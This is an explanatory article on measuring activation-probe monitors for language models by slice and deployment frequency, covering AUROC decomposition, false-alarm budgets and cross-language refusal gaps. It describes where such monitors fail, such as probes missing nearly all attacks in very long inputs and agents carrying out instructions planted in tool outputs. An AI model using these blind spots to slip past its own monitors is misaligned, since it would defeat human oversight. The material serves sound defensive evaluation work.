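# Reporting probe and interpretability metrics by slice and by how often cases occur in use

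## What a probe measures and how its results become one number

A probe is a small classifier trained on a larger model's internal activations to detect a property of the input, the output or the model's upcoming behaviour. In a language model, the property might be that a user wants help with a cyberattack, or that the model is about to refuse a request. Researchers usually summarise a probe's quality with one number from one test set, often accuracy or a ranking score called AUROC. Because this number averages over many kinds of cases, it can stay high even when the probe does badly on a rare kind. Researchers can address this by reporting results by slice, such as language, format, topic or conversation length, and by reweighting them by how often each kind of case occurs in use.

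### From activations to a decision

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, typically several thousand. These lists, called activations, are intermediate results the model uses to predict the next token. Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers, but combinations of them often vary with things people can name, and a probe is a test for one such thing.

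*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on the features of each layer, without changing the model, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. They wanted to know where in a network the information becomes easy to use. An average over all images is a reasonable measure for that purpose, but a much poorer one when a probe is used to decide about individual requests.

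To train a probe on text, a researcher collects examples with a label y, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, runs each through the model, and records the activations at one layer. In the simplest version the researcher then averages the activations over all tokens to get a single vector x, and the probe's score is

s = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any sum to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights w, one for each number in x, and the offset b, to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)] averaged over the examples. The loss is large when a positive example has a low score or a negative example has a high one. Suppose a toy model has two activations per token, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A message whose averaged activations are (0.9, 0.3) gets the sum 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0 and a score of about 0.73. Unless somebody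 has checked the calibration, there is no reason to treat this score as a probability and expect 73% of such messages to be positive.

Somebody has to pick a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The probe flags the toy message at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

Probes are attractive as monitors mainly because they cost little to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second, equally capable language model could double the bill, whereas a probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* a roughly millionfold saving from probes that perform comparably to medium-sized language-model monitors. Google has since deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions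 of Gemini, so the quality of these small classifiers now matters in practice as well as in research.

### The basic rates

Suppose a test set has 100 positive and 900 negative messages, and a probe flags 80 of the positives and 45 of the negatives at the chosen threshold.

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the probe flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%.
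- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that the probe flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. A threshold together with its TPR and FPR is an operating point.
- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are positive: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 80 of 125, or 64%. It would drop to about 1.6% at the same TPR and FPR if only one message in 1,000 were positive.
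- AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive is ahead in three of the four pairs, and AUROC is 0.75.
- A slice is a subset of test cases with a stated attribute in common. If 200 of the 1,000 messages are in Spanish, those 200 are the Spanish slice.
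- The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs that the model receives in real use. If 2% of real messages are in Spanish, the test set, at 20%, holds ten times too many.

Suppose a probe is meant to detect requests for help with a cyberattack, and its test set contains 1,000 such requests. Of these, 900 are short messages, and the probe misses 45 of them (5%). The other 100 appear in long conversations, and the probe misses 60 of them (60%). It misses 105 of the 1,000 requests in total, a pooled miss rate of 10.5%.

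The pooled miss rate of 10.5% is wrong for both kinds of request. It is about twice the 5% rate for short messages and less than a fifth of the 60% rate for long conversations. Long conversations make up a tenth of the positives but more than half of the misses. If the developers cut the miss rate on short messages from 5% to 3%, the pooled rate falls to 8.7%, which looks like a general improvement even though the rate for long conversations hasn't changed. An attacker who learns of the weakness can send only long conversations, which raises the miss rate for their requests to 60%.

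The macro-average, which is the plain mean of the two slice scores, is 32.5%. It measures what the miss rate would be if both kinds of request were equally common, which makes it different from the 10.5% figure but no more correct.

### Three choices behind a single score

Before a real evaluation produces a number, someone has to decide which cases to test, how much weight to give each one, and where to put the threshold. The invented example changes only the weights.

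The Gemini study is unusually open about how it combines probe results into one number. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for cyber misuse on nine slices, four of harmless requests and five of attacks. The harmless slices include hard negatives, which resemble attacks in wording or topic, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. The summary error gives a false positive on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false positive on a hard negative 2. The team picked each probe's threshold by minimising this weighted error on validation data, which differ in distribution from the test data. A plain mean of the nine published error rates gives a very different picture of two of the simpler probes than the weighted error does.

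| | Linear probe, mean over tokens | Linear probe, highest running average |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted test error, as published | 6.18% | 8.63% |
| Plain mean of the nine error rates | 35.0% | 15.8% |
| Miss rate, attacks in very long inputs | 99.13% | 1.73% |
| FPR, multi-turn hard negatives | 8.20% | 75.41% |

The mean probe does better than the other probe with the published weights, but much worse with equal weights. The published weights are defensible, because a monitor that keeps interrupting ordinary users is of little use, and Kramár and colleagues give their reasons for them. But a reader who saw only the 6.18% could not tell that the probe had missed nearly every attack hidden in a very long input. Even a full table of results would not have shown this if the team had left that slice out of the test.

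AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but using a probe to flag cases still requires one. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 across their test sets, yet their best probe detects only 43% of high-stakes conversations (those in which a mistake could do serious harm) when they hold the FPR at 1%. They conclude that such a probe could not be used alone where false positives directly affect users, though it may work well as a first filter for a check that needs more compute. An AUROC pooled over slices also compares positives from one slice with negatives from another.

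Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a starker gap in a monitor that predicts whether an AI agent will carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. That is fewer than the minimum of 40 cases Gao had fixed beforehand, and the result is weak evidence about agents in general. Still, if the cases are independent, zero out of 38 is hard to reconcile with a true detection rate much above 8%. Gao also shows that the FPR depends on what counts as one case. A 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt becomes a 40.1% chance of at least one in a task with ten independent attempts, because 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.401.

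### Why test sets differ from traffic

Test sets seldom have the same mix of cases as real use, often for good reason. Positive cases are rare, so a modest random sample of traffic might contain none. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) train probes on a few examples of misbehaviour and hundreds or thousands of harmless ones, but test them on equal numbers of each so that the imbalance does not distort their metrics. McKenzie and colleagues also balanced their test sets half and half. They removed conversations that GPT-4o, which they used for labelling, had rated as ambiguous or had labelled with low confidence, although a deployed probe also receives ambiguous conversations.

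Many test sets also consist of short English sentences built from templates. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, used the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" to make one true and one false statement for each city. The false countries were drawn in proportion to their frequency among the true statements, so that a probe could not succeed by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true. This is careful experimental design, but people would rarely type such sentences into a chatbot.

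Real conversations are longer and more mixed. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, about 41% have more than one turn and 3.7% have more than ten. *ShareChat* (2025), which covers several chatbots, averages 4.62 turns per conversation, compared with 2.52 in *WildChat*; 61.8% of its conversations are in English and 18.0% in Japanese. Neither collection is a random sample of all chatbot use, and the differences between them suggest that there is no single deployment distribution to copy, because the mix depends on the product and its users.

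Such differences sometimes matter a great deal. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a probe meant to distinguish test prompts from real ones labelled 94.5% of real-use prompts as tests after the researchers rewrote them in the format of a benchmark. Some test sets are broader than those built from templates. The high-stakes study, for example, used medical transcripts, tool-use logs and multi-turn dialogues, but it balanced those too.

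### Where disaggregated reporting comes from

Reporting results by group is older than probes. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required drug companies to break down clinical trial results by groups such as age, race and gender. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cites this as a precedent for its own proposal. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model, and its results should be "disaggregated", meaning given separately for each relevant factor and for combinations of factors, with the decision thresholds and, where possible, confidence intervals. This requires somebody to know which groups to look at. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where nobody had labelled the groups. A radiologist reviewed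 the errors of a chest X-ray classifier and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed were often those without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. The classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, the pooled score mostly measured how well the classifier recognised patients whom doctors had already treated, who are in far less danger than untreated patients.

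Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) made the argument for AI as a whole in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science*. Their main example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but erred on 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They asked researchers to report breakdowns, explain how they aggregate results, and publish the result for every test case. One analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues did the last of these in full. Reporting habits have changed slowly. *Position: Evaluation of ECG Representations Must Be Fixed* (2026) surveyed papers on models that read heart recordings and found that 35.71% gave no results for individual tasks and 42.86% gave no confidence intervals for their main results. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*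 (2026) notes that model cards only recommend reporting results by slice, and proposes a new kind of card that requires it. Even with such a requirement, researchers could slice results only by recorded attributes. This is now standard in medical imaging, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that it cannot expose failures tied to features of the image signal that no clinical log contains.

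## Computing results slice by slice

Breaking results down by slice takes almost no extra computing, because one run on the test set produces all the scores. The order of the decisions matters, because a team that has already seen the scores can choose slices where its probe does well, or adjust the threshold until the worst slice looks tolerable, even without meaning to mislead anyone.

### The procedure

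1. Declare the slices in writing before running the probe on the test set. "Long conversations" is too vague to be a slice, but "more than ten turns" will do.
2. Label every test case with the attributes that define the slices. A long conversation in Spanish belongs to two slices, so the slice counts can add up to more than the size of the test set.
3. Choose one threshold on separate data and freeze it.
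4. For each slice, report the number of positives and negatives, the TPR and the FPR, with a confidence interval for each rate.
5. Compute the pooled score last, and print it beside the slice results.

In the invented test set, the probe flags 80 of the 100 positive messages and 45 of the 900 negative ones. If 20 of the set's 200 Spanish messages are positive, the results might split as follows, with 95% Wilson intervals (a standard interval for proportions) in brackets.

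| | Positives flagged | TPR | Negatives flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 12 of 20 | 60% (39–78%) | 18 of 180 | 10% (6.4–15.3%) |
| Other languages | 68 of 80 | 85% (76–91%) | 27 of 720 | 3.8% (2.6–5.4%) |
| Pooled | 80 of 100 | 80% (71–87%) | 45 of 900 | 5% (3.8–6.6%) |

The pooled FPR is 5%, but the FPR on Spanish messages is 10%. The interval for Spanish starts at 6.4%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The Spanish TPR is less certain because there are only 20 positives, and its interval runs from 39% to 78%. A test of the 25-point gap in TPR gives a z-score of 2.5, so a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time if the true rates were equal. Without the counts, a reader couldn't tell which of the two differences is more certain.

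A slice without positives has no TPR, and its table cell should stay empty because a zero would look like a measurement. Each of the nine slices in the Gemini study contains either only harmless requests or only attacks, so each has one error rate and no AUROC.

Researchers who declare slices in advance can still look for others later. The radiologist who noticed the role of chest drains did so by reading a classifier's errors. But a search for bad slices tends to pick out those that scored badly partly by chance, so slices found this way will on average look worse than they are. Researchers should mark them as exploratory and test them again on fresh cases.

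### What goes into a pooled AUROC

The pooled TPR is a weighted average of the slice TPRs, and the same holds for the FPR but not for AUROC. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that a classifier can rank cases well within every group and still have a poor overall AUROC, because its scores aren't comparable across groups.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the exact relation for any number of groups. To derive it, draw one positive and one negative at random. The positive comes from slice i with probability p_i, the share of all positives that are in that slice. The negative comes from slice j with probability q_j, the share of all negatives in that one. The two draws are independent, so this combination has probability p_i × q_j. Now write A_ij for the probability that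 a positive from slice i outscores a negative from slice j, with ties counted as half. Adding up all the combinations gives

AUROC = Σ_i Σ_j p_i × q_j × A_ij.

The terms with i = j contain the ordinary slice AUROCs, and the rest compare a positive from one slice with a negative from another. These cross-slice terms carry half the weight when there are two equal slices and 90% when there are ten, in which case the pooled AUROC depends mostly on comparisons that the slice AUROCs don't include. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of clinical prediction models, writes out the four terms for two groups and notes that the pooled AUROC can reach 1 only when all four probabilities are 1.

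Two invented cases show how far the pooled figure can move, and that it can move in either direction.

In the first, two slices have the same number of positives and the same number of negatives, and the probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on each. Assume that the scores of positives and of negatives follow bell curves of equal width. Now raise every score in slice 2 by the distance between the average positive and the average negative. The order within slice 2 stays the same, and so does its AUROC. But the positives in slice 1 now have the same distribution of scores as the negatives in slice 2, which makes A_12 equal to 0.50. In the other direction, positives from slice 2 almost always outscore negatives from slice 1, and A_21 is 0.995. Each term has a weight of 0.25, so

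AUROC = 0.25 × (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.995) ≈ 0.82.

The drop from 0.90 reflects a real problem for anyone who uses one threshold for both slices. A threshold with a pooled FPR of 5% gives slice 1 an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of about 10%, and slice 2 an FPR of 9.9% and a TPR of about 70%. At that threshold, the probe catches 40% of all positives. Separate thresholds, each set for an FPR of 5%, would catch 57% of the positives in each slice.

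In the second case the probe is poor on both slices, with an AUROC of 0.60 on each. Slice 1 contains 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, and slice 2 contains the rest. Every score in slice 1 is higher than every score in slice 2.

| Positive from | Negative from | Weight | Probability of correct order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 | Slice 1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.054 |
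| Slice 1 | Slice 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.810 |
| Slice 2 | Slice 1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Slice 2 | Slice 2 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.054 |

The contributions add up to 0.918. A probe that only recognised which slice a message came from would score 0.90 on this test set. If slice 1 consisted of tool-use logs and slice 2 of chat messages, the researchers would have built a fairly good detector of tool-use logs but might believe it was a good detector of misuse.

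Medical statisticians have long known about both effects. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) simulates a diagnostic marker that works equally well at two study centres but gives higher readings at one of them. When 36% of patients at one centre and 83% at the other had the disease, the pooled curve of TPR against FPR overstated the marker's accuracy. When 50% had the disease at both centres, the pooled curve understated it. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a real example of the first effect. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) explains that men with prostate cancer tend to be older than men without it, and that older men tend to have higher PSA levels even without cancer. Some of the discrimination in the pooled curve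 therefore comes from age alone.

Slice AUROCs can also mislead when read without the cross-slice terms. Kallus and Zhou used the COMPAS data, which record whether criminal defendants reoffended, to train a model to give higher scores to defendants who did not reoffend. The AUROC was slightly higher among Black defendants (0.737) than among white defendants (0.701), but comparisons across the groups favored white defendants. A Black defendant who did not reoffend outscored a white defendant who reoffended violently in only 60.4% of pairs. With the races exchanged, the figure was 81.3%. The company behind the COMPAS risk tool had defended it against charges of bias partly by citing similar AUROCs within each group, and Kallus and Zhou show that this comparison can't settle whether the tool is biased.

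Printing every cross-slice term soon gets unwieldy, since ten slices have 90 of them. *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (2019) uses a shorter format for classifiers of abusive comments. It compares each slice with all the data outside it (the background) and reports three AUROCs. The first is computed within the slice. The second compares the slice's negatives with background positives, and is low when the classifier scores harmless comments in the slice too high. The third compares the slice's positives with background negatives, and is low when the classifier scores abusive comments in the slice too low. In the shifted example above, the problem would show up as a within-slice AUROC of 0.90 for slice 1 beside an AUROC of 0.50 for its positives against background negatives.

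Researchers who need a single number can leave out the cross-slice terms. Janes and colleagues describe a covariate-adjusted AUROC, which is the average of the slice AUROCs weighted by each slice's share of the positives. It is 0.90 in the first example and 0.60 in the second. This is the right summary for a probe with a separate threshold in each slice, as doctors have suggested for PSA by age. It overstates the performance of a probe with one threshold for all traffic, or of a review queue that sorts all conversations by score, because cross-slice comparisons matter in both. Separate thresholds also require the system to know each incoming case's slice, which is easy for language or length but impossible for an attribute that only a human labeller could assign.

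### What counts as one case

A probe might score each token, message, conversation or attempt at a task, but the people who handle its alarms usually deal with whole conversations or tasks. If a harmless task has n separately scored rows, each with an FPR of p, and errors are independent across rows, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is why a 5% FPR rises to 40.1% over ten independent attempts. At the same 5% per row, the chance is 22.6% for five rows and 64.2% for twenty.

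Real rows are rarely independent. If the same feature of a task sets off the probe every time, a task with ten rows is no more likely to have a false alarm than a task with one. If no two rows in a task ever raise false alarms together, ten rows at 5% each give the task a 50% chance of a false alarm. The FPR per task can be anywhere from 5% to 50% for the same FPR per row, and Gao stresses that testing more rows won't narrow this range. To find the FPR per task, the researchers have to group the rows by task and count the tasks with an alarm.

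This matters especially when comparing slices. Suppose a probe has a 5% FPR per row on both single-question chats and ten-step agent tasks. The two slices look the same in a table of row-level rates, but reviewers may have to open 5% of the harmless chats and 40% of the harmless tasks. A pooled row-level AUROC also counts a fifty-row task fifty times as heavily as a one-row chat.

Confidence intervals also have to account for messages that come from the same conversation. A hundred messages from five conversations give much less information than a hundred messages from a hundred conversations, so an interval that ignores the difference will be too narrow. A common remedy is the bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many random resamples of the data. When the data come in clusters, Janes and colleagues advise resampling whole clusters. They do this with newborn hearing tests, where results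 from a baby's two ears are hardly independent.

Overlap between training and test data raises the same issue. In a public dataset for predicting refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 distinct requests in the test set also appeared in the training set. The overlap did little to inflate the monitor's scores, but showing this required separating the repeated requests from the new ones. On the new requests, the monitor's AUROC was 0.943, slightly above the 0.935 for the full test set, and its TPR at a threshold set for 5% false alarms was 70.7%, slightly below the 71.9% for the full set.

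### How many negatives a slice needs

If a threshold is set at the score that only 5% of the available negatives exceed, its true FPR will often be above 5%, because a threshold that fits the sample exactly is too low about as often as it is too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with 1,000 cases each, about half of them negative. The true FPR stayed below 5% in only about half of the datasets, and cross-validation did no better.

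A developer who wants more assurance than a coin toss needs a stricter threshold, and there is a minimum number of negatives below which no threshold will do. Let α be the largest acceptable FPR and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The strictest threshold that n negatives can supply is the highest of their scores. The true FPR at that threshold is above α only if all n scores fell below the point that a share α of all negatives exceed. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance for all n is (1 − α)^n. Setting this to at most δ and solving for n gives

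n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the minimum is 29 negatives for a 10% budget, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The negatives must be independent of each other, come from the same population as the cases the probe will run on, and be absent from its training data. A developer who wants a separate 1% threshold for each of nine slices therefore needs at least 2,691 such negatives, and reweighting the test set raises that number further.

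The minimum number of negatives allows only a very cautious threshold. With 69 negatives and a 5% false-positive limit, Gao had to use the highest negative score, which none of them exceeds. With 100 negatives the second-highest score was enough, and with 372 the twelfth-highest, which about 3% of them exceed. A larger sample lets the developer set a lower threshold, with a false-positive rate closer to 5%, and so catch more positives.

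The formula also helps when reading a slice table. If a slice has only 20 negatives and the probe flags none of them, the true FPR could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 5% takes 59 negatives with no false alarms. The uncertainty in the TPR depends instead on the number of positives, and a threshold certified to have a low FPR may still miss every positive.

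### Four monitors with a fixed false alarm budget

Gao's audit applies these rules to four monitoring tasks. In each, Gao compared a monitor that uses only the visible text, a probe on activations, and a combination of the two. Gao set the thresholds on separate calibration data, using false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence, and kept them fixed for the test.

The first task was to recognise high-stakes conversations in the dataset of McKenzie and colleagues. The second was to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, before the model had written anything. The third was the task with planted instructions described earlier, which came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The fourth was to predict whether an agent would fail at its task in ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that operate websites. The table shows the combined monitor for the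 first two tasks and the main activation probe for the last two.

| Task | Calibration negatives | AUROC | TPR, 5% budget | TPR, 10% budget | Actual FPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Web task failures | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | none |

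The gap between the high AUROC (0.957) and the low TPR (64.2%) is partly due to the small calibration set. With only 69 negatives, the threshold for the 5% budget was so strict that the FPR on the test set was 0.7%. The threshold for the 10% budget gave an FPR of 2.3% and caught 74.2% of the positives, so a threshold with an actual FPR of 5% on the same data would have caught at least as many. The refusal monitor had far more calibration data, so its result is better evidence that AUROC alone only loosely constrains the TPR at a low FPR.

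On the refusal data, AUROC and TPR at a fixed FPR budget moved in opposite directions when Gao retrained the activation monitor to rank well only where the FPR is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while its TPR at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao calls this exploratory because the test results were already known, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered the TPR. Still, the example shows that the probe with the highest AUROC can perform worse at the FPR budget where it will be used.

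The results for planted instructions are the most striking and need the most care to interpret. A variant of the probe that averages activations over the whole request has an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the AUROC counts single attempts and each of the 38 cases is a group of ten attempts. When each group counts as one case, the main probe has an AUROC of 0.803, and it caught two of the 38 at the 5% budget. The exact 95% interval for that catch rate is 0.6% to 17.8%, which is poor even at the upper end.

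At the 10% budget, the same probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 negative cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a count this high would have been about 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the threshold evidently did not transfer to the test cases. More calibration cases of the same sort would not have helped. A developer who calibrates on last month's traffic faces the same risk whenever the mix of tasks changes.

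The text-based monitor had an FPR of 2.7% on these cases at the 5% budget, but both of its false alarms came from tasks set in Slack, the workplace chat program, where its FPR was 14.3%. These rates imply only 14 negative Slack cases, and the exact interval for two out of 14 runs from about 2% to 43%. Two false alarms placed at random among the 75 negatives in the benchmark's four groups of tasks would land in the same group at least a quarter of the time. The monitor's correct detections at this budget were also all in Slack, so the pattern may be real, but there are too few cases to tell how large it is.

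The web agent test set held 2,237 scored moments, but these came from a small number of task templates, and the template is the right unit to count. Only 23 independent templates were available as calibration negatives, fewer than the minimum of 29 for a 10% budget or 59 for 5%. With so few, Gao's procedure sets no threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm. Its FPR is zero only for that reason, and Gao reports the result as an abstention rather than a perfect score.

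The audit is limited by its single author, its small samples, and its reliance on one model with seven billion parameters for the two agent tasks. Gao had also seen earlier results on the first two datasets before fixing the analysis. The results depend heavily on the ten-attempt unit, which is unusual because it suits a system that retries the same task many times. With one attempt per case, the text-based monitor caught five of 14 positive cases at the 5% budget, compared with two of 38 with ten attempts. Gao does not claim that probes fail in general. On high-stakes conversations, adding activations to a simple text classifier raised the TPR at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points. The audit is better evidence for the procedure, and for how much can go wrong in turning a monitor with a measured AUROC into a working alarm, than for the quality of probes.

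### Small slices and chance findings

The Slack result illustrates a fair objection to slicing in general. If researchers cut a test set of 1,000 cases into 20 slices, many will be tiny, some will look bad by chance, and the team may spend weeks on a weakness that doesn't exist. Slicing by combinations of attributes makes the problem worse. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and six are Hispanic women over 80. Eight of the test set's 32 combinations of gender, age and race have fewer than ten patients. Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category, which hides whether the model fails on them.

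A report should at least give confidence intervals, which show that two errors in 14 cases are weaker evidence than 200 errors in 1,400, even though the error rate is the same. Confidence intervals alone don't correct for the number of slices, though. If a probe works equally well on 20 slices and the researchers test each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64.2%, assuming the tests are independent.

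The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. *A strategy for validation of variables derived from large-scale electronic health record data* uses it when a classifier must pass on both precision and its counterpart for unflagged cases. Splitting a 5% risk into 2.5% for each measure raises the number of patient charts that doctors have to review by about 42%. In the Spanish example, chance alone would produce a TPR gap that large about 1% of the time. That would count as a finding if Spanish were the only slice, but not if it were one of ten, where the limit is 0.5%. The FPR gap, with a probability below 0.1%, would count as a finding in both cases.

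When the aim is to certify that every slice stays within its false alarm budget, the correction guards against false reassurance. The developer should replace δ with δ/K in the formula for the minimum number of negatives, where K is the number of slices. With ten slices, each slice then needs 104 negatives instead of 59 for a 5% budget, and 528 instead of 299 for a 1% budget. The increase is modest because the minimum grows with the logarithm of K. A strict correction can do harm when the aim is to spot weaknesses, because it hides real failures in small slices along with spurious ones. A team could reasonably follow up uncorrected warnings with new test cases and apply the correction only to the claims it publishes.

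Partial pooling goes further and changes the estimates themselves. The idea is to pull the raw rate of each slice towards the overall rate, strongly when the slice is small and weakly when it is large. In one standard version,

estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)] × (raw rate − m),

where m is the overall rate, τ² is the variance of the true rates between slices, and σ²/n is the variance that comes from sampling only n cases. Suppose the overall FPR is 5% and true slice rates typically differ from it by three percentage points. A slice with two false alarms among ten negatives has a raw FPR of 20% and an estimate of 7.4%. A slice with 100 false alarms among 500 negatives has the same raw FPR, but its estimate is 18.6%.

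Herlihy and colleagues extend this with a regression that predicts each group's result from its attributes. The estimate for a small slice, such as long Spanish conversations, could draw on data from other Spanish conversations and other long ones. Each combination also has its own term, so the model can represent a weakness that appears only in that combination. A penalty on the size of the terms controls how much the estimates draw on data from other slices. Without a penalty, the method returns the raw slice rates, and a very large penalty makes all the estimates equal. Cross-validation picks a value in between.

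To test the method, they treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the full population, drew samples of 5,000, and compared the estimates with the known results for each group. Their regression and two simpler forms of partial pooling were much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The test used a model that predicts hospital readmission, not a probe, but the method requires only a rate and a sample size for each slice.

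The same framework can test whether slices differ at all, which is often a better first question than which slice is worst. In the hospital data, the FPR varied between groups by more than chance or the recorded clinical factors could explain. The test detected no variation in the miss rate, but Herlihy and colleagues warn against reading this as equal performance, since the intervals were so wide that large differences could have gone unnoticed. Positives are usually the scarcer class in tests of probes too, so a lack of significant differences in miss rate will often be weak evidence that the miss rates are equal.

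Partial pooling also has a drawback that matters more for a misuse monitor than for a hospital. It improves accuracy on average by assuming that an extreme result in a small slice is mostly luck. If a probe really does fail on one rare format, pooling will pull that slice's result towards the average and make the failure look milder than it is. An attacker who can choose the format can exploit that failure regardless of the average. Reports should therefore show the raw counts next to the pooled estimates, and a slice that an attacker could choose needs more test cases before anyone relies on its pooled estimate.

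## Results by language

Developers do most safety training in English, and language models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little text on the web. In 2026 two research teams gave conflicting explanations for this gap. Each team trained a probe on well-resourced languages to detect harmful requests, then tested it on other languages, but the teams used different kinds of harmless prompts in their tests.

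### A gap in refusals

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports refusal rates for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages have more than 1% each, seven medium-resource languages have between 0.1% and 1%, and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) have less than 0.1%. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages.

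Refusal rates also vary a lot within tiers. Llama refuses 92.7% of harmful prompts in English but only 57.0% in Japanese, which is also a high-resource language. Qwen's highest refusal rate for harmful prompts among the low-resource languages is 43.5%, in Yoruba, but it also refuses 39.8% of harmless Yoruba prompts, so its refusals barely separate the two. In Amharic it refuses 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones.

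A model might answer a harmful request in Swahili because its activations don't represent the harm, or because they do but the model still doesn't refuse. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues built a probe from prompts in the ten high-resource languages. They averaged the activations of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts, took the difference between the two averages as a "harmfulness direction", and scored each prompt by its projection onto that direction. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, and well above chance in the worst ones. But harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages. The team concluded that the models represent the harm, but that the scores often fall below the range in which the models refuse.

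Their interventions support part of this. Removing the direction from the activations almost eliminated refusals in Qwen. Adding it restored many of the missing refusals in low-resource languages, though it had to be added more strongly in these languages. One or two labelled examples per class in the target language were often enough to improve the probe's threshold. One system used 32 examples per class, adding the direction when it classified a prompt as harmful and removing it otherwise. This raised refusals of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless prompts from 9.9% to 12.7%.

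If this account is right, a developer can train one probe on well-resourced languages and only has to set a new threshold for each other language.

### Shifted scores and lost separation

A low TPR in one language may have either of two causes, and a table that lists only the TPR can fail to distinguish them. The scores may all be lower than in English while harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, which a new threshold fixes. Or the scores of harmful and harmless prompts may overlap, in which case no threshold separates them well.

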